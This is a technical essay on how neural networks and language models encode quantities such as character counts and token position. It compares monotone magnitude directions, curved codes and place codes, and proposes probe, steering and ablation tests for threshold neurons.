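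Spread the 150 counts over half of the circle, from −90° to 90°, with the same six coordinates. The coordinate sin θ now increases at every count, so it is already a magnitude direction. Its steps are very uneven, about 48 times smaller at the ends of the range than in the middle. Adding some of the second harmonic fixes this. The readout

sin θ − ¼ sin 2θ

has a slope of ½ + cos θ − cos² θ, which stays between ½ and ¾ over the entire range. It is a magnitude direction with nearly equal steps, so the same weights work for every c. The other coordinates still bend, and those bends are what keep neighbouring counts far enough apart for tests such as "equals c".

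The monotone direction has lower resolution in exchange for this convenience. At the middle of the range, the steepest readout for a given amount of noise has weights of 1, 2 and 3 on sin θ, sin 2θ and sin 3θ, and is 7.7 times as steep as the monotone one. But a network couldn't use it alone for a threshold there, because it turns negative again at 74° and would put every count above 137 on the wrong side. The ripple causes errors here, unlike in the best-fitting step, because these weights are optimized only for counts next to the threshold. A useful readout has to lie somewhere between the monotone and steepest ones, depending on how often counts close to c occur.

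Word statistics give a reason to expect open curves of this sort in language models. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) assume that how often two words for times or places occur together, relative to how common each word is, depends only on the distance between them. They prove that a word embedding model, which learns one vector per word from co-occurrence alone, then arranges the words along sine and cosine waves, with the slowest waves the largest. Months form a closed loop, and historical years form an open curve. The predicted shapes matched both embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the internal vectors of large language models.

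Karkada and colleagues also explain why linear probes do so well on these curves. A probe for the position x has to approximate the function f(x) = x by combining the available waves, and the first few already get close. They prove that, for a one-dimensional quantity, the mean squared error falls at least as fast as one over the number of components. The proof also covers closed curves, where no direction is monotone. With three harmonics, the best probe on a full circle reaches an R² of 0.83, although its readout wobbles as it rises and then drops back where the circle closes. A high R² is therefore evidence only of a roughly increasing readout. Plotting the readout against the quantity is a better way to check whether thresholds would work, because the plot shows any reversals.

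The probe also has to be tested on values it was not fitted to. When Karkada and colleagues fitted probes for historical years, the training error fell to zero once the number of components reached the number of training years, while the error on other years peaked. A readout with as many free weights as training values can fit any labelling of those values.

A direction on an open curve can be useful for a threshold test even if it isn't monotone over the whole range. In the formula that Karkada and colleagues derive for quantities with two ends, the largest component is a sine wave that completes between half a cycle and a full cycle over the range, so it turns back a little at both ends. The size of the reversal depends on how fast co-occurrence declines with distance. If co-occurrence falls by a factor of e (about 2.7) over half of the range, the wave rises through the middle 77%. The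 reversals affect a threshold test only if they bring the readout back across the threshold, which in this case doesn't happen for any threshold in the middle 55% of the range. With 150 counts, one neuron reading this component could test for any c from about 35 to 115 by changing its bias, and would be right for every count.

Gurnee and colleagues found that in Claude 3.5 Haiku, six dimensions hold 95% of the variation between the average vectors for the 150 character counts, so the curve through those vectors is far from straight. A linear probe still recovers the count almost perfectly, so the model has a direction along which the projection rises almost monotonically with the count, whether or not any neuron reads it.

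Single neurons can be mixed in the same way. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* found that in every model it examined, the activity of the best number-tuned neuron correlated with the number at between 0.68 and 0.98 on held-out data. Some of the bell-shaped neurons kept nearly the same tuning curve whether the number appeared as "17" or as "seventeen". The two codes can also occupy successive stages, as in the models of number perception that Chen and Verguts point to, where monotone units come first and supply the input from which number-selective units develop. A threshold neuron in such a network could take its input from the earlier stage without adding up the place-coded units.

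## When each code is the better one to learn

A network can run a threshold test on any of these codes, so needing one such test doesn't determine which code it should learn. The choice depends more on the full set of responses that later units must build from the quantity. Salinas worked this out for sensory neurons in the brain, and his model applies to any layer followed by a linear readout.

### Sensory units as building blocks

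In the model, K sensory neurons respond to M stimuli and drive a larger number of downstream neurons, which represent motor neurons. Each downstream neuron has a target, its desired response to every stimulus, and approximates it with a weighted sum of the sensory responses. The sensory tuning curves therefore serve as basis functions. Their shapes matter because there are fewer curves than targets and the responses are noisy.

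Salinas rates a set of tuning curves by an error E, which is 0 if the downstream neurons can match every target and 1 if their responses have nothing in common with the targets. He assumes the best possible weights for each set of curves, so E depends only on the curves, their noise, how often each stimulus occurs, and the correlation matrix Φ of the targets. The entry of Φ for stimuli k and l is the desired response to k times the desired response to l, averaged over all targets.

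The eigenvectors of Φ are the patterns that the targets share, and each eigenvalue measures how much of the targets its pattern accounts for. If all stimuli are equally likely, the eigenvalues add up to M. A single neuron whose tuning curve is an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ has an error of

E = 1 − (λ/M) · ρ/(1 + ρ),

where ρ is the neuron's mean squared response divided by its noise variance. With K noiseless neurons, the lowest possible error is

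E = 1 − (λ₁ + … + λ_K)/M,

where the sum runs over the K largest eigenvalues. If the targets resemble each other, a few eigenvalues are large and a few neurons are enough. If the targets are unrelated, most eigenvalues are close to 1, and the network needs almost as many neurons as there are stimuli.

We can apply these formulas to threshold tests on 50 values of n. The targets are the 49 steps "n > c", each shifted to average zero, with a bias supplying the shift. The eigenvectors are cosine waves. The slowest completes half a cycle over the range, so it is monotone, and it accounts for 61% of the targets' variance. One noiseless unit with this curve leaves an error of 0.39, and the best sets of two, four and eight units leave errors of 0.24, 0.13 and 0.07. If the targets are tests for n = c instead, all 49 non-zero eigenvalues are equal, and even eight units leave an error of 0.84.

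These figures assume a downstream neuron without a nonlinearity. A ReLU neuron's weighted sum only has to cross zero at c, so the targets can be n − c for every c, and a single noiseless monotone unit then has no error. Tests for n = c also need fewer units. Two units that carry n and n² are enough, because ½ − (n − c)² is positive only at c. The activations of those two units trace a parabola, so the code that tests equality with the fewest units is already a curve. This code is sensitive to noise because the margin at c is tiny compared with the range of n².

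### Four kinds of target

Salinas searched numerically for the best sets of two, four and eight curves for 50 stimuli. Four parameters set the height, centre, width and slope of each curve, which could be single-peaked or monotone. He computed Φ from 5,000 random targets in each of four classes:

| Targets | Best tuning curves |
|---|---|
| Fast oscillations | Single-peaked and narrow |
| Slow oscillations | Single-peaked and broad |
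| Rising or falling sigmoids with random midpoints | Monotone |
| Rising or falling exponentials | Monotone |

The sigmoids are softened threshold tests with different values of c. Monotone curves remained best for monotone targets when Salinas raised the noise, limited the neurons' total activity, made some stimuli more common than others, or used a different formula for the curves. Robinson (2006), in *For Some Sensory Neurons, Motor Response Shapes Their Output*, adds that single-peaked curves could also produce monotone responses, but monotone curves did so most accurately, with the fewest neurons and the highest noise tolerance.

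Changing only how often each stimulus occurred never produced monotone curves. Demanding higher accuracy in one part of the range didn't produce them either, because a stimulus's probability and its importance weight the error in the same way. These changes mostly moved the peaks and altered their widths.

Some quantities need both kinds of curve. Binocular disparity indicates how far an object is in front of or behind the point an animal is looking at. Salinas reasoned that large disparities trigger a stereotyped eye movement, while many actions are possible near zero. Targets with this structure produced a mixture of monotone, peaked and intermediate curves, similar to those recorded in visual area V4. A character count that a model uses for both thresholds and exact matches would be a similar case.

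The error can't fully determine the tuning curves. Without noise, any invertible mixing of the curves leaves the error unchanged if the weights undo the mixing. With equal, independent noise, this holds for any rotation. Salinas therefore restricted the curves' shapes. When he required only positive, bounded responses and sparse weights, many curves had several peaks, although their overall monotonicity still followed the targets. A rotation makes no difference in the residual stream, so his result there is more about which functions of n the stream should contain than about how individual units should be tuned.

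Peaked curves have advantages that the error doesn't measure. Salinas notes that learning is local, so a change for one value doesn't disturb the others. Peaked units can also represent two values at once, whereas two values added along a magnitude direction look like a single third value.

### How comparisons produce a line

A network may learn a magnitude direction from learning which of two items comes first, without any threshold tests. *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons* (Singh, 2026) studies transitive inference, in which a learner sees that A comes before B and B before C, and must infer that A comes before C.

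Suppose each item i has an embedding hᵢ, and the network orders items by the score sᵢ = w · hᵢ, where w is a fixed unit vector. The training data require each score to exceed the previous one by at least γ. Weight decay pulls a network's weights towards zero. Singh treats it as choosing, from the embeddings that meet this requirement, those with the smallest total squared length.

Any part of hᵢ perpendicular to w adds length without changing the score. The best embeddings have no such part, so they all lie on one line. The remaining problem is to minimise the sum of the squared scores. For N items, this sum equals N times the squared mean score, plus 1/N times the sum of (sⱼ − sᵢ)² over all pairs. The scores of items i and j must be at least |j − i|γ apart, and equal gaps of γ achieve that minimum for every pair at once. The best scores are therefore equally spaced and centred on zero. Singh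 reaches the same result by shifting blocks of items.

The proof assumes that the embeddings can move and that nothing else reads them. Cheng and Lippl (2026), in *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization*, start from fixed, orthogonal item vectors, as in a one-hot code, and train only a readout. In the simplest version of their model, the ranks appear in the readout's weights. The same preference for short weights thus produces a magnitude direction when the embeddings can move and a graded readout of a place code when they are fixed.

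Singh trained one-layer transformers with about 50,000 parameters on only the neighbouring pairs from ordered lists of 10, 15 or 20 items. The networks learned those pairs almost immediately. Much later, they began to order distant pairs correctly as their embeddings gathered along a line. With 15 items, an item's position on the main axis of variation correlated at 0.96 with its rank. Even when every answer was right, the network's confidence increased with the distance between the items.

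This distance effect is evidence against step-by-step reasoning. *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* (2026) shows that comparing two noisy stored ranks becomes more accurate as the distance between them grows, while stepping from item to item becomes less accurate. In *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* (2025), a transformer that had learned seven items from neighbouring pairs showed the same effect. Cheng and Lippl found it in language models they fine-tuned to rank invented sports teams. But a graded readout of a place code would also produce the effect, so only Singh's measurements of the embeddings are evidence about which code is stored.

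Those measurements come from the training step with the best accuracy on distant pairs. Both the accuracy and the line deteriorated afterward. Runs without weight decay never formed a line, so weight decay seems necessary, but it didn't preserve the line once it formed. Singh acknowledges that the proof describes the best solution and not the course of training.

A preference for small weights doesn't always favour a magnitude direction, either. In *A mathematical theory of relational generalization in transitive inference*, Lippl, Kay and colleagues (2024) found that models which add a separate contribution from each item are automatically transitive. Networks that learned their own hidden features generalised poorly, because keeping the hidden weights small led to a local code without transitivity. Exceptions in the data can also disrupt the order. When Cheng and Lippl trained their model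 on one pair that contradicted the ranking, the learned ranks typically ran backwards between those two items. A threshold neuron that takes these ranks as input would make errors in that range.

Singh also examined the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B without further training. The order of the digits correlated at about 0.81 with the second-largest component of their vectors, but the order of the months correlated at only 0.41. With twelve months, an unrelated component would correlate that strongly about one time in five. Linear probes for digits, months and size adjectives pointed in nearly orthogonal directions, so the model has no general magnitude direction that a threshold neuron could use for all three.

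### Why the ends of the line spread out

In Singh's networks, the middle items bunched together and the end items lay further out than equal spacing would put them. Singh argues that the ends can drift outward with less penalty because an end item appears in one constraint and every other item in two. This doesn't follow from the stated problem, because the end items also have only one constraint each in the proof, where the solution is equal spacing. Moving outward also adds the most penalty at the ends, since the penalty s² rises fastest far from zero. For scores of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, the total penalty is 10, and widening just the two end gaps to 1.5 raises it to 14.5.

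The stretching does follow if the gaps have no fixed minimum, as in actual training, where the loss falls smoothly as a gap widens and weight decay favors narrower gaps. Narrowing a gap brings all the items beyond it closer to zero, which reduces the weight decay penalty in proportion to the sum of the scores on one side. For 15 equally spaced items, with scores from −7 to 7, that sum is 7 at an end gap and 28 at the two middle gaps, so weight decay pushes the middle gaps to narrow four times as strongly as the end gaps.

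Cheng and Lippl solved this softer problem for a squared loss. In their solution, an item's rank is proportional to the hyperbolic sine of its distance from the middle of the list. The gap between items j and j + 1 is then

cosh((N/2 − j)κ) / cosh(Nκ/2),

where the target gap is 1 and κ increases with the strength of the weight penalty. Every gap falls short of the target, but the end gaps fall short least. With 15 items and κ = 0.2, the end gaps are 0.84 and the middle ones 0.43. As κ approaches zero, all the gaps approach 1 and the spacing becomes equal. A network that partly memorises each pair as a unit has a κ above zero even if it fits the training data exactly.

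If stretching alone caused Singh's correlation of 0.96, κ would be about 0.4, and the end gaps would be six to seven times as wide as the middle ones. A network that learned its order this way would have the least room for error on thresholds in the middle of the range.

### What one dimension can't resolve

Singh's embeddings collapse onto a line because they are used only for a single readout. Gurnee and colleagues argue that a model counting characters needs more dimensions, partly because noise makes neighbouring counts on a line hard to distinguish.

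After normalisation, counts differ only in angle. A straight line that misses the origin spans less than 180° as seen from the origin, so 150 counts along it are on average no more than 1.2° apart. The closed curve keeps all counts at the same vector length and places neighbouring counts 5.2° apart with three harmonics and 22° apart with 15.

The resolution argument applies to threshold tests only to the extent that cases close to c matter. They matter a lot in line breaking, where one character can decide whether a word fits. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, two dimensions hold 92% of the variation for the number of characters remaining, which covers a smaller range than the count itself. Gurnee and colleagues attribute this to the smaller range, as expected from the resolution argument. But a smaller range would probably need fewer waves under other explanations too.

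### A threshold from two one-dimensional codes

Their other argument is about comparing the count x with a line width y that also varies. An attention head scores each earlier token by taking the dot product of a query computed from the current token and a key computed from the earlier one. Gurnee and colleagues argue that with one-dimensional codes, the head could only multiply x by y, so the score would rise steadily and have "no natural threshold".

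That is correct if the query and key contain only multiples of x and y, but not if each also has a constant coordinate. If the query is (x, 1) and the key is (1, −y), their dot product is x − y, which is zero when the count reaches the line width. This is also a rotation, because the key is (y, 1) after a quarter turn. It requires only a constant component, like the one that can fix a neuron's threshold under normalisation.

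Softmax then turns the score into a soft threshold. Suppose that the line width y is stored at one newline token, and that the head has one other token to attend to, with a score of 0. The attention weight on the newline is

e^(β(x − y)) / (e^(β(x − y)) + 1),

where β depends on the size of the head's weights. The result is ½ at x = y. With β = 1, it is 0.73 one character past the line width and 0.95 three characters past. Giving the other token a score of −5β moves the threshold to five characters before the edge.

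This works only if ordinary tokens have very low scores. If 100 of them had a score of 0, the threshold would move up by ln(100)/β, or 4.6 characters at β = 1. Normalisation changes the steepness, but the threshold stays at x = y if the competing score is zero. Increasing β doesn't solve the resolution problem, because it amplifies the count and the noise along the magnitude direction equally.

A rotated curved code's score is highest at one difference between x and y and lower on both sides, so it detects that the count is about to reach the line width. The boundary heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku work this way. This is enough for wrapped text, where the count seldom goes far past the edge. The monotone score x − y is better when the difference can be large in either direction.

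### Geometry from the statistics of text

These arguments all start from what the network must compute, but Karkada and colleagues trace the circles and open curves in language models to co-occurrence in the training text. When they removed all co-occurrences between pairs of months from the statistics of Wikipedia, the months still formed a circle in 1,000-dimensional embeddings, because seasonal words such as "ski" carry the same information. They conclude that the geometry is largely independent of the task, although models then use it, for example in line breaking.

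This is compatible with Salinas's finding that stimulus statistics alone never produce monotone curves, because he varied how often single values occur, while Karkada and colleagues study which values occur together. A language model learns by predicting text, so the words that appear with a value are also among its targets, and co-occurrence plays the role of Salinas's matrix Φ.

If co-occurrence declines slowly enough with distance to be almost linear over the whole range, its matrix, after centring and rescaling, is the same as the Φ of threshold tests at every value of c. The text's statistics and a need for threshold tests then both predict an open curve whose largest component is a monotone half-cycle, with smaller ripples on top, so we can't tell from finding such a curve in a model which of them produced it.

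Similar shapes can have different origins elsewhere too. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) distinguishes between two circles. Month features form one that matches how often they are active together, while the one in a network trained on modular addition holds the sines and cosines of the numbers. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) found that language models can learn features from which a linear classifier reads a number's remainder after division, for instance by 10, when trained either on general text or on addition problems with numbers that span several tokens. Such features don't help with thresholds, since 7 and 97 have the same last digit.

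Character counts fit the co-occurrence theory less well than months or numbers do. The theory's proofs are about words, and no word stands for "character 42 of this line". Text statistics can shape the code for the count only through what tends to come next at each count. The count mainly affects whether a line break comes next, and predicting the line break is the task.

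## Neurons that switch at a token position, and how to test what they read

A token's position in the input is a simpler quantity than a character count, and some models receive it directly. OPT, a family of open language models from Meta, adds a learned vector for the position to each token's vector. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) made the first systematic survey of the OPT neurons that switch on or off at particular positions, covering models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. The MLP neurons in these models are ReLUs, so each is either active or exactly zero, and the survey recorded only which.

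The inputs were texts of 2,048 tokens from Wikipedia, mathematics problems and computer code. Let f_p be the fraction of texts in which a neuron is active at position p, and f its average over all positions. Voita and colleagues scored each neuron by the mutual information between its activity and the position,

I = (1/2048) Σ_p [ f_p log(f_p/f) + (1 − f_p) log((1 − f_p)/(1 − f)) ],

and called it positional if I was above 0.05.

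This cut-off is loose enough that, with natural logarithms, a neuron active in 34% of texts in the first half of the input and 66% in the second half would pass. But a perfect threshold neuron passes only if it has at least 18 positions on each side of its threshold, so the survey would miss one that is active at just the first ten tokens. The score also ignores the order of the positions, so a neuron active at every odd position gets the same 0.69 as one active throughout the first half. To find threshold neurons, one has to look at the curve of f_p itself.

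### Thresholds, bands and model size

Voita and colleagues sorted the curves by shape. Some neurons were always active over one range of positions and never active over another. Most of these switched once, at some position c, and these single-switch neurons are the closest match to the threshold units of the earlier sections. Oscillatory neurons switched repeatedly, so each was active in several separate bands. Neurons in a third group reached only one extreme, either always active or never active. For example, one might never be active after position 500 and be active before it only in some texts, so its activity depends on both position and content.

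The second layer of the 125-million-parameter model had ten strongly oscillatory neurons with nearly the same pattern, each shifted along the input. Together they covered all 2,048 positions, and none was redundant. This looks like a place code, except that each neuron has several preferred ranges of positions.

Oscillatory neurons were the most common positional type in models below 6.7 billion parameters, and the larger models had none. Between 13 and 66 billion parameters, the neurons that reached both extremes also disappeared, and those that reached only one became more common. Clean position thresholds are therefore a feature of small and medium OPT models. Voita and colleagues suggest that larger models rely less on absolute position.

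They also trained two new 125-million-parameter models for 300,000 batches each, one with position vectors and one without. The model without them still developed neurons that switch once at some position, but no oscillatory ones. Too little training may be part of the reason, since in the model with position vectors, strong positional neurons were present after 50,000 batches but oscillatory ones appeared only in the 300,000-batch run.

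### A monotone signal from attention

A model without position vectors can still compute a token's position, because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (2022) conjectures that such models estimate how many tokens each token can attend to. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (2023) proves that, with suitable weights, they can recover the absolute position.

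Suppose the first token carries a marker of size 1 and a head attends equally to all p available tokens. The head then outputs 1/p, which always falls as p grows. A neuron could threshold this signal at any position, but one extra token lowers it by about 0.009 at position 10 and by only about a millionth at position 1,000. If the model without position vectors used such a signal, its thresholds at late positions should be blurred or need very large weights.

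A transformer can carry a signal of token position without any training. Chi, Fan and colleagues (2023) showed in *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* that the variance of the attention output shrinks at later positions in the input, even in a randomly initialised transformer without position vectors. The effect persisted in a fully trained model.

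The nearest thing to a position threshold in a more recent model may work this way. In *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) removed the usual start marker from inputs to Llama-3.1-8B and found that the length of the first layer's attention output fell from 0.87 at the first token to 0.82 at the second, 0.66 at the ninth and 0.59 at the 65th. Within two layers, the MLPs gave the first token's vector the massive activations that can act as biases, which is in effect a test for "position less than 1".

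A neuron can't read a vector's length with a single weight vector, but normalisation can turn the length into a projection, which it can read. In Peng and colleagues' simplified model, every token contributes a vector with the same component α along a shared direction and a random component perpendicular to it. Averaging more tokens shrinks the random part and leaves α unchanged, so the vector gets shorter while its projection onto the shared direction stays the same. Dividing by the length therefore makes the projection rise with position. With equal attention and α² = 0.45, which fits the overall fall in length in Llama-3.1-8B, the normalised projection is 0.67 at the first token, 0.94 at the ninth and 0.99 at the 65th. The calculation ignores everything else in the residual stream, but it shows how a model could get a magnitude direction for position without any earlier layer writing one.

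### Position in later models

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) applied the same mutual-information procedure to GPT-2 models trained from different random initializations. It again found positional neurons with various patterns, concentrated in the first three layers. GPT-2 also adds learned position vectors, so Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues found it slightly surprising that the model uses neurons to compute functions of position that those vectors could supply directly.

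Most current models use rotary embeddings (RoPE) instead of such vectors. RoPE rotates queries and keys so that, for given contents, an attention score depends only on the distance between the two tokens. There seems to be no published survey of threshold neurons in these models, but there is evidence that part of their position signal is monotone.

In *Mitigate Position Bias in LLMs via Scaling a Single Hidden States Channel*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) averaged the stream vectors of several models over 2,000 random strings and looked for single coordinates that rise or fall steadily with position. They found them in most layers, in models with and without RoPE. Through experiments, they traced these coordinates mainly to the causal mask, which stops tokens from attending to later ones. They smoothed each coordinate over 100 tokens and accepted some that were only roughly monotone,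 so their search would find a rising coordinate as readily in a curved code as in a straight one.

Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, measured how much absolute position improves predictions of attention scores beyond the distance between tokens. In Llama-3.2-3B, it explained a further 30% of the variance for the first five tokens and 0.3% from position 200 onward. If MLP neurons receive a similar signal, position thresholds in current models should be mostly near the start of the input.

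### What a step leaves open

A neuron that switches once at position c could be reading a magnitude direction or adding up place-coded units above c, and its on/off curve is compatible with both.

The threshold neurons and band neurons in OPT could both come from one curved code, so even the contrast between them doesn't establish what they read. Suppose position lies on a curve made of sine and cosine waves, like the curves in the earlier sections. A ReLU neuron that reads one of the faster waves is active in repeated bands, and neurons that read it at different phases have shifted copies of those bands. A neuron that reads the slowest wave, which completes only half a cycle over the input, switches once.

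The readout before the ReLU contains more information than the on/off record, because the ReLU sets everything below the threshold to zero. On a straight magnitude direction, the average readout should keep falling as the quantity drops further below c. A sum over one-hot units should give two flat levels with a jump between them. As in the earlier noise example, errors cluster around c on a magnitude direction but not in the one-hot code. These curves only narrow the possibilities, though, because a logarithmic or 1/p signal also flattens at high values and a compressed place code rises gradually.

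### Comparing weights and predicting the threshold

The weights are more direct evidence. They can be compared with the position signal by averaging the normalised stream vector at each position over many texts and fitting a linear probe for position. The neuron and the probe should use the same input, so the normalisation's learned scale has to go into the neuron's weights and any learned offset into its bias.

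A high cosine between the neuron's weights and the probe's is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose 2,048 positions have a one-hot code, and a neuron has a weight of 1 on every unit above c and a bias of −½. The probe's weights rise steadily from unit to unit. After subtracting the mean from each set of weights (a constant added to every weight acts only as a bias here), the cosine is √(3q(1 − q)), where q is the fraction of positions above c:

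| Neuron switches at | Cosine with the probe | Switch predicted from the probe's direction alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.87 | 1,024 |
| 1,536 | 0.75 | 1,479 |
| 1,741 | 0.62 | 1,961 |
| 1,843 | 0.52 | Never active |

The last column gives the position where the readout would cross zero if we kept only the neuron's average input and the part of the position signal along the probe's direction. If the model encoded position on a straight magnitude direction with no interference, every cosine would be 1 and every prediction would be correct. To distinguish the two codes, we need neurons that switch near the ends of the range, because measurements of a neuron that switches in the middle would fit both codes, however precise they were.

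The prediction is circular if it uses the full average vector for each position. Putting that vector into the neuron's formula only recomputes the neuron's average input, so the predicted threshold will be close to the real one under any code. The prediction has to use one direction, and it has to be tested on texts that were not used to find that direction.

A low cosine can also mislead, because a neuron's weights may tilt away from d to cancel interference. Let the stream be nd + k(d + e), where k varies from text to text and d and e are orthogonal unit vectors. A readout with weights d − e returns n exactly, but its cosine with d is only 0.71. A probe fitted to the same stream has the same tilt, so it is a fairer comparison than d. In the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small, two random vectors typically have a cosine of about ±0.04, so a cosine of 0.2 is far above chance but accounts for only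 4% of the squared length of the neuron's weights. Neurons in the same layer that don't respond to position are a better baseline than random vectors.

Comparing threshold neurons with each other avoids some of these problems. The comparison uses only the part of each weight vector that lies in the space spanned by the differences between the average position vectors. If neurons that switch at 500 and 1,500 read a magnitude direction, these parts should be parallel, or point in opposite directions if one neuron is active below its threshold and the other above. If they read the one-hot code, the cosine between these parts would be 0.34.

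These tests need changes for the gated neurons in Qwen3, Llama-3 and Mistral, which have no bias in the formula *Prox* (2026) gives. The gate's weights determine where the neuron switches, so those are the weights to compare with the probe. In the prediction, the constant component of the stream has to replace the bias. The second weight vector needs a separate check because it can change the sign of the output.

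### Shifting the stream along the direction

Suppose each extra position moves the residual stream by a vector v on average. Adding 100v just before the MLP should then make a token at position 500 look like one at 600. A neuron that reads a magnitude direction and normally switches on at 600 should now switch on at 500. Shifts of other sizes, in either direction, should move the switching position in proportion.

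Adding a fixed vector shifts a neuron's readout by the same amount at every position, whatever the code. How far the switch moves depends on the slope of the readout. If the readout is a ramp, the switch moves steadily as the shift grows. In a one-hot code, the readout has two flat levels, so the switch stays at c until the shift lifts the lower level above zero, and then the neuron is active everywhere. In a compressed place code, the switch moves a little before it jumps.

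The direction for this test is the difference between average stream vectors at distant positions. The probe's weights are the wrong choice because the probe tilts away from interference, and the stream doesn't move in that tilted direction. Normalisation can also spoil the result, since adding a long vector changes the scale of everything else. Holding the scale at its original value, or making the shift after normalising, avoids this.

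The main test needs two controls. In the first, vectors of the same length in other directions, such as the difference between two texts at the same position, should not move the switch in a regular way. The second replaces the whole average vector for position 500 with the one for position 600. This should move the switch under either code, so it can't distinguish the two. But if the switch doesn't move, the neuron isn't getting its position information from those averages, and the main test is uninformative.

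In an intervention of this type on Mistral-7B, Yu and colleagues gave the model a list of key-value pairs and subtracted a constant from one monotone coordinate at the tokens of a single pair. Attention to that pair rose sharply. The coordinate therefore affects behaviour, but the experiment was about attention and did not measure a switch point. Scaling the coordinate in every layer made the model unstable, so their final method changes only the attention from the last token, in the middle layers.

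### Removing one place feature

If a neuron adds up place-coded units, removing one unit should leave a local gap in its response. For example, a neuron that is active from 60 onward would be inactive between 90 and 95 but respond normally on both sides. If the neuron reads a straight magnitude direction d instead, there is no separate unit for 90 to 95. Any direction that carries position overlaps with d, so removing it would change the response across the whole range.

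GPT-2 small is a convenient model for trying this. *Understanding positional features in layer 0 SAEs*, a 2024 research note, examined a sparse autoencoder trained on the input to the model's first layer, which is the sum of a token vector and a position vector. About 50 of the autoencoder's 24,576 features were positional. Each covered one range of positions, except those for the first few tokens. Before the ReLU, the features' activations were close to sine waves that rose above zero only once.

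Subtracting a place feature changes the stream only over the range where that feature is active. This can leave a local gap in the neuron's response whether the neuron sums place-coded units or reads a magnitude direction running through a curved code, so the gap is weak evidence for either. A better test removes each feature in turn and plots the change in the neuron's readout against the feature's preferred position. If the neuron takes a plain sum over the units above c, the readout drops by the same amount for every feature above c and doesn't change for features below it. If the neuron reads a magnitude direction, the drop grows steadily with the preferred position, and removing a feature for low positions raises the readout.

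The dictionary adds its own errors. Neighbouring position vectors in GPT-2 are very similar, so their features overlap, and removing one may leave much of the position signal in the next one. The autoencoder was trained only on texts of up to 128 tokens, and beyond that length its positional features responded as if the tokens were much earlier in the text. The test should therefore use texts of at most 128 tokens. Removing a non-positional feature of similar size at the same tokens shows how much of the gap would come from removing any such feature.

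Removing a probe's direction from the stream can also fail when the signal is spread over many directions, because the probe has found only one of them. When Ruscio and colleagues removed the direction that best predicted position in Llama-3.2-1B, the effect of absolute position on attention fell by only 3%, while switching off 52 randomly chosen attention heads reduced it by 17%. Removing one direction is a much smaller intervention than switching off 52 heads, so removing a random direction would have been a closer control. Still, the small effect fits their conclusion that the position signal is spread over many directions.

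### Ablating the neuron

None of the tests so far shows that the model uses the neuron. To test this, one can fix the neuron's output and measure how the model's predictions change. Zero is a natural value for a ReLU threshold neuron because the neuron already outputs zero on one side of c. Predictions should then change only at tokens on the active side and at later tokens that attend to them. Using the neuron's average output instead would change its output on both sides, since the average lies between the two states.

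*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) zeroed groups of neurons and compared the change in next-token probabilities with the change from zeroing other neurons. In a test of neurons that switch at a token position, the comparison neurons should come from the same layer, be active about as often, and have output weights of similar length. Otherwise, a large effect may reflect only how much the neurons add to the residual stream.

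If removing a neuron has no effect, the result is hard to interpret. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues found many near-duplicate neurons in GPT-2, including 105 that respond to the marker at the start of a text, so removing one may change little. Removing all the neurons with similar thresholds together is more informative. A neuron's effect may also not show in the immediate predictions. Voita and colleagues report that the output weights of strongly positional neurons don't seem to favour any meaningful set of words, so these neurons may act mainly through later layers. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues tested one such route for a different kind of neuron in GPT-2 medium. They deleted its contribution only from the input of a single attention head. The head's attention to the start marker fell and its output grew, so one thing the neuron does is reduce that head's output.

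## Line length in wrapped text

Older networks that read one character at a time instead of tokens could track line length more easily. In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks* (2015), Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei trained LSTMs, which carry memory cells from one character to the next, on *War and Peace* and on the Linux source code. One cell's value started high on each line and fell slowly with every character until the next newline.

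An LSTM updates a cell's value v to f·v + i·g, where f, i and g depend on the current character and the network's recent state. If f is near 1 and i·g is a small negative constant, the value falls by the same amount with each character, and a newline can reset it. The cell is then a monotone code in a single unit, so one threshold on it could signal that a line is nearly full. The evidence for such a cell is a sample of text coloured by the cell's value, which doesn't show how exactly the cell counts.

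The mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku is more elaborate. Gurnee and colleagues wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, in steps of 5, and by the third line the model predicted newlines in the right places with high probability. In their main example, the line width is 50 characters and the current line reads "element with atomic number 13, also called". The next word, "aluminum", doesn't fit, so the model predicts a newline. If the atomic number is changed to 50, the next word is "tin", which fits.

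| Quantity | Value in the example | Where the model represents it |
|---|---|---|
| Character count, n | 42 | Current token, from the first two layers |
| Line width, y | 50 | Newline tokens |
| Characters remaining, m = y − n | 8 | Current token, about a third of the way through the layers |
| Length of the next word with its space, j | 9 | Current token, late layers |
| Whether j exceeds m | Yes | Current token, late layers |

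### How attention heads build the count

Gurnee and colleagues describe a way for a single attention head to count characters. The head attends to the last newline by default and moves a fixed share α of its attention to each later token. The newline adds nothing to the output, while each later token adds a vector along a shared magnitude direction, with a length proportional to its number of characters. The output along that direction is then α times the character count. Since the shares can't add up to more than 1, the head can handle at most 1/α tokens.

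The real heads divide the range of character counts between them. In the first layer, each important head attends only to the newline for the first few tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over recent tokens until the newline gets none. One head shifts between about the fourth and the eighth token. While it attends to the newline, its output favours counts of 5 to 20 and disfavours counts of 30 to 80. Afterwards, its output favours a count of about 40, adjusted down if the recent tokens are short and up if they are long. Other heads shift earlier or later.

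The output of each first-layer head lies almost along a straight line. A head therefore acts much like a soft threshold unit for the number of tokens since the newline, and several heads together form a rough thermometer code. Gurnee and colleagues don't offer this interpretation, but it would explain why the sum of the heads' outputs is curved and still supports a good linear probe. As the line of text gets longer, one head after another moves the sum along its own direction, so the path bends each time a new head takes over. The projection onto a mixture of these directions keeps rising unless the directions oppose each other.

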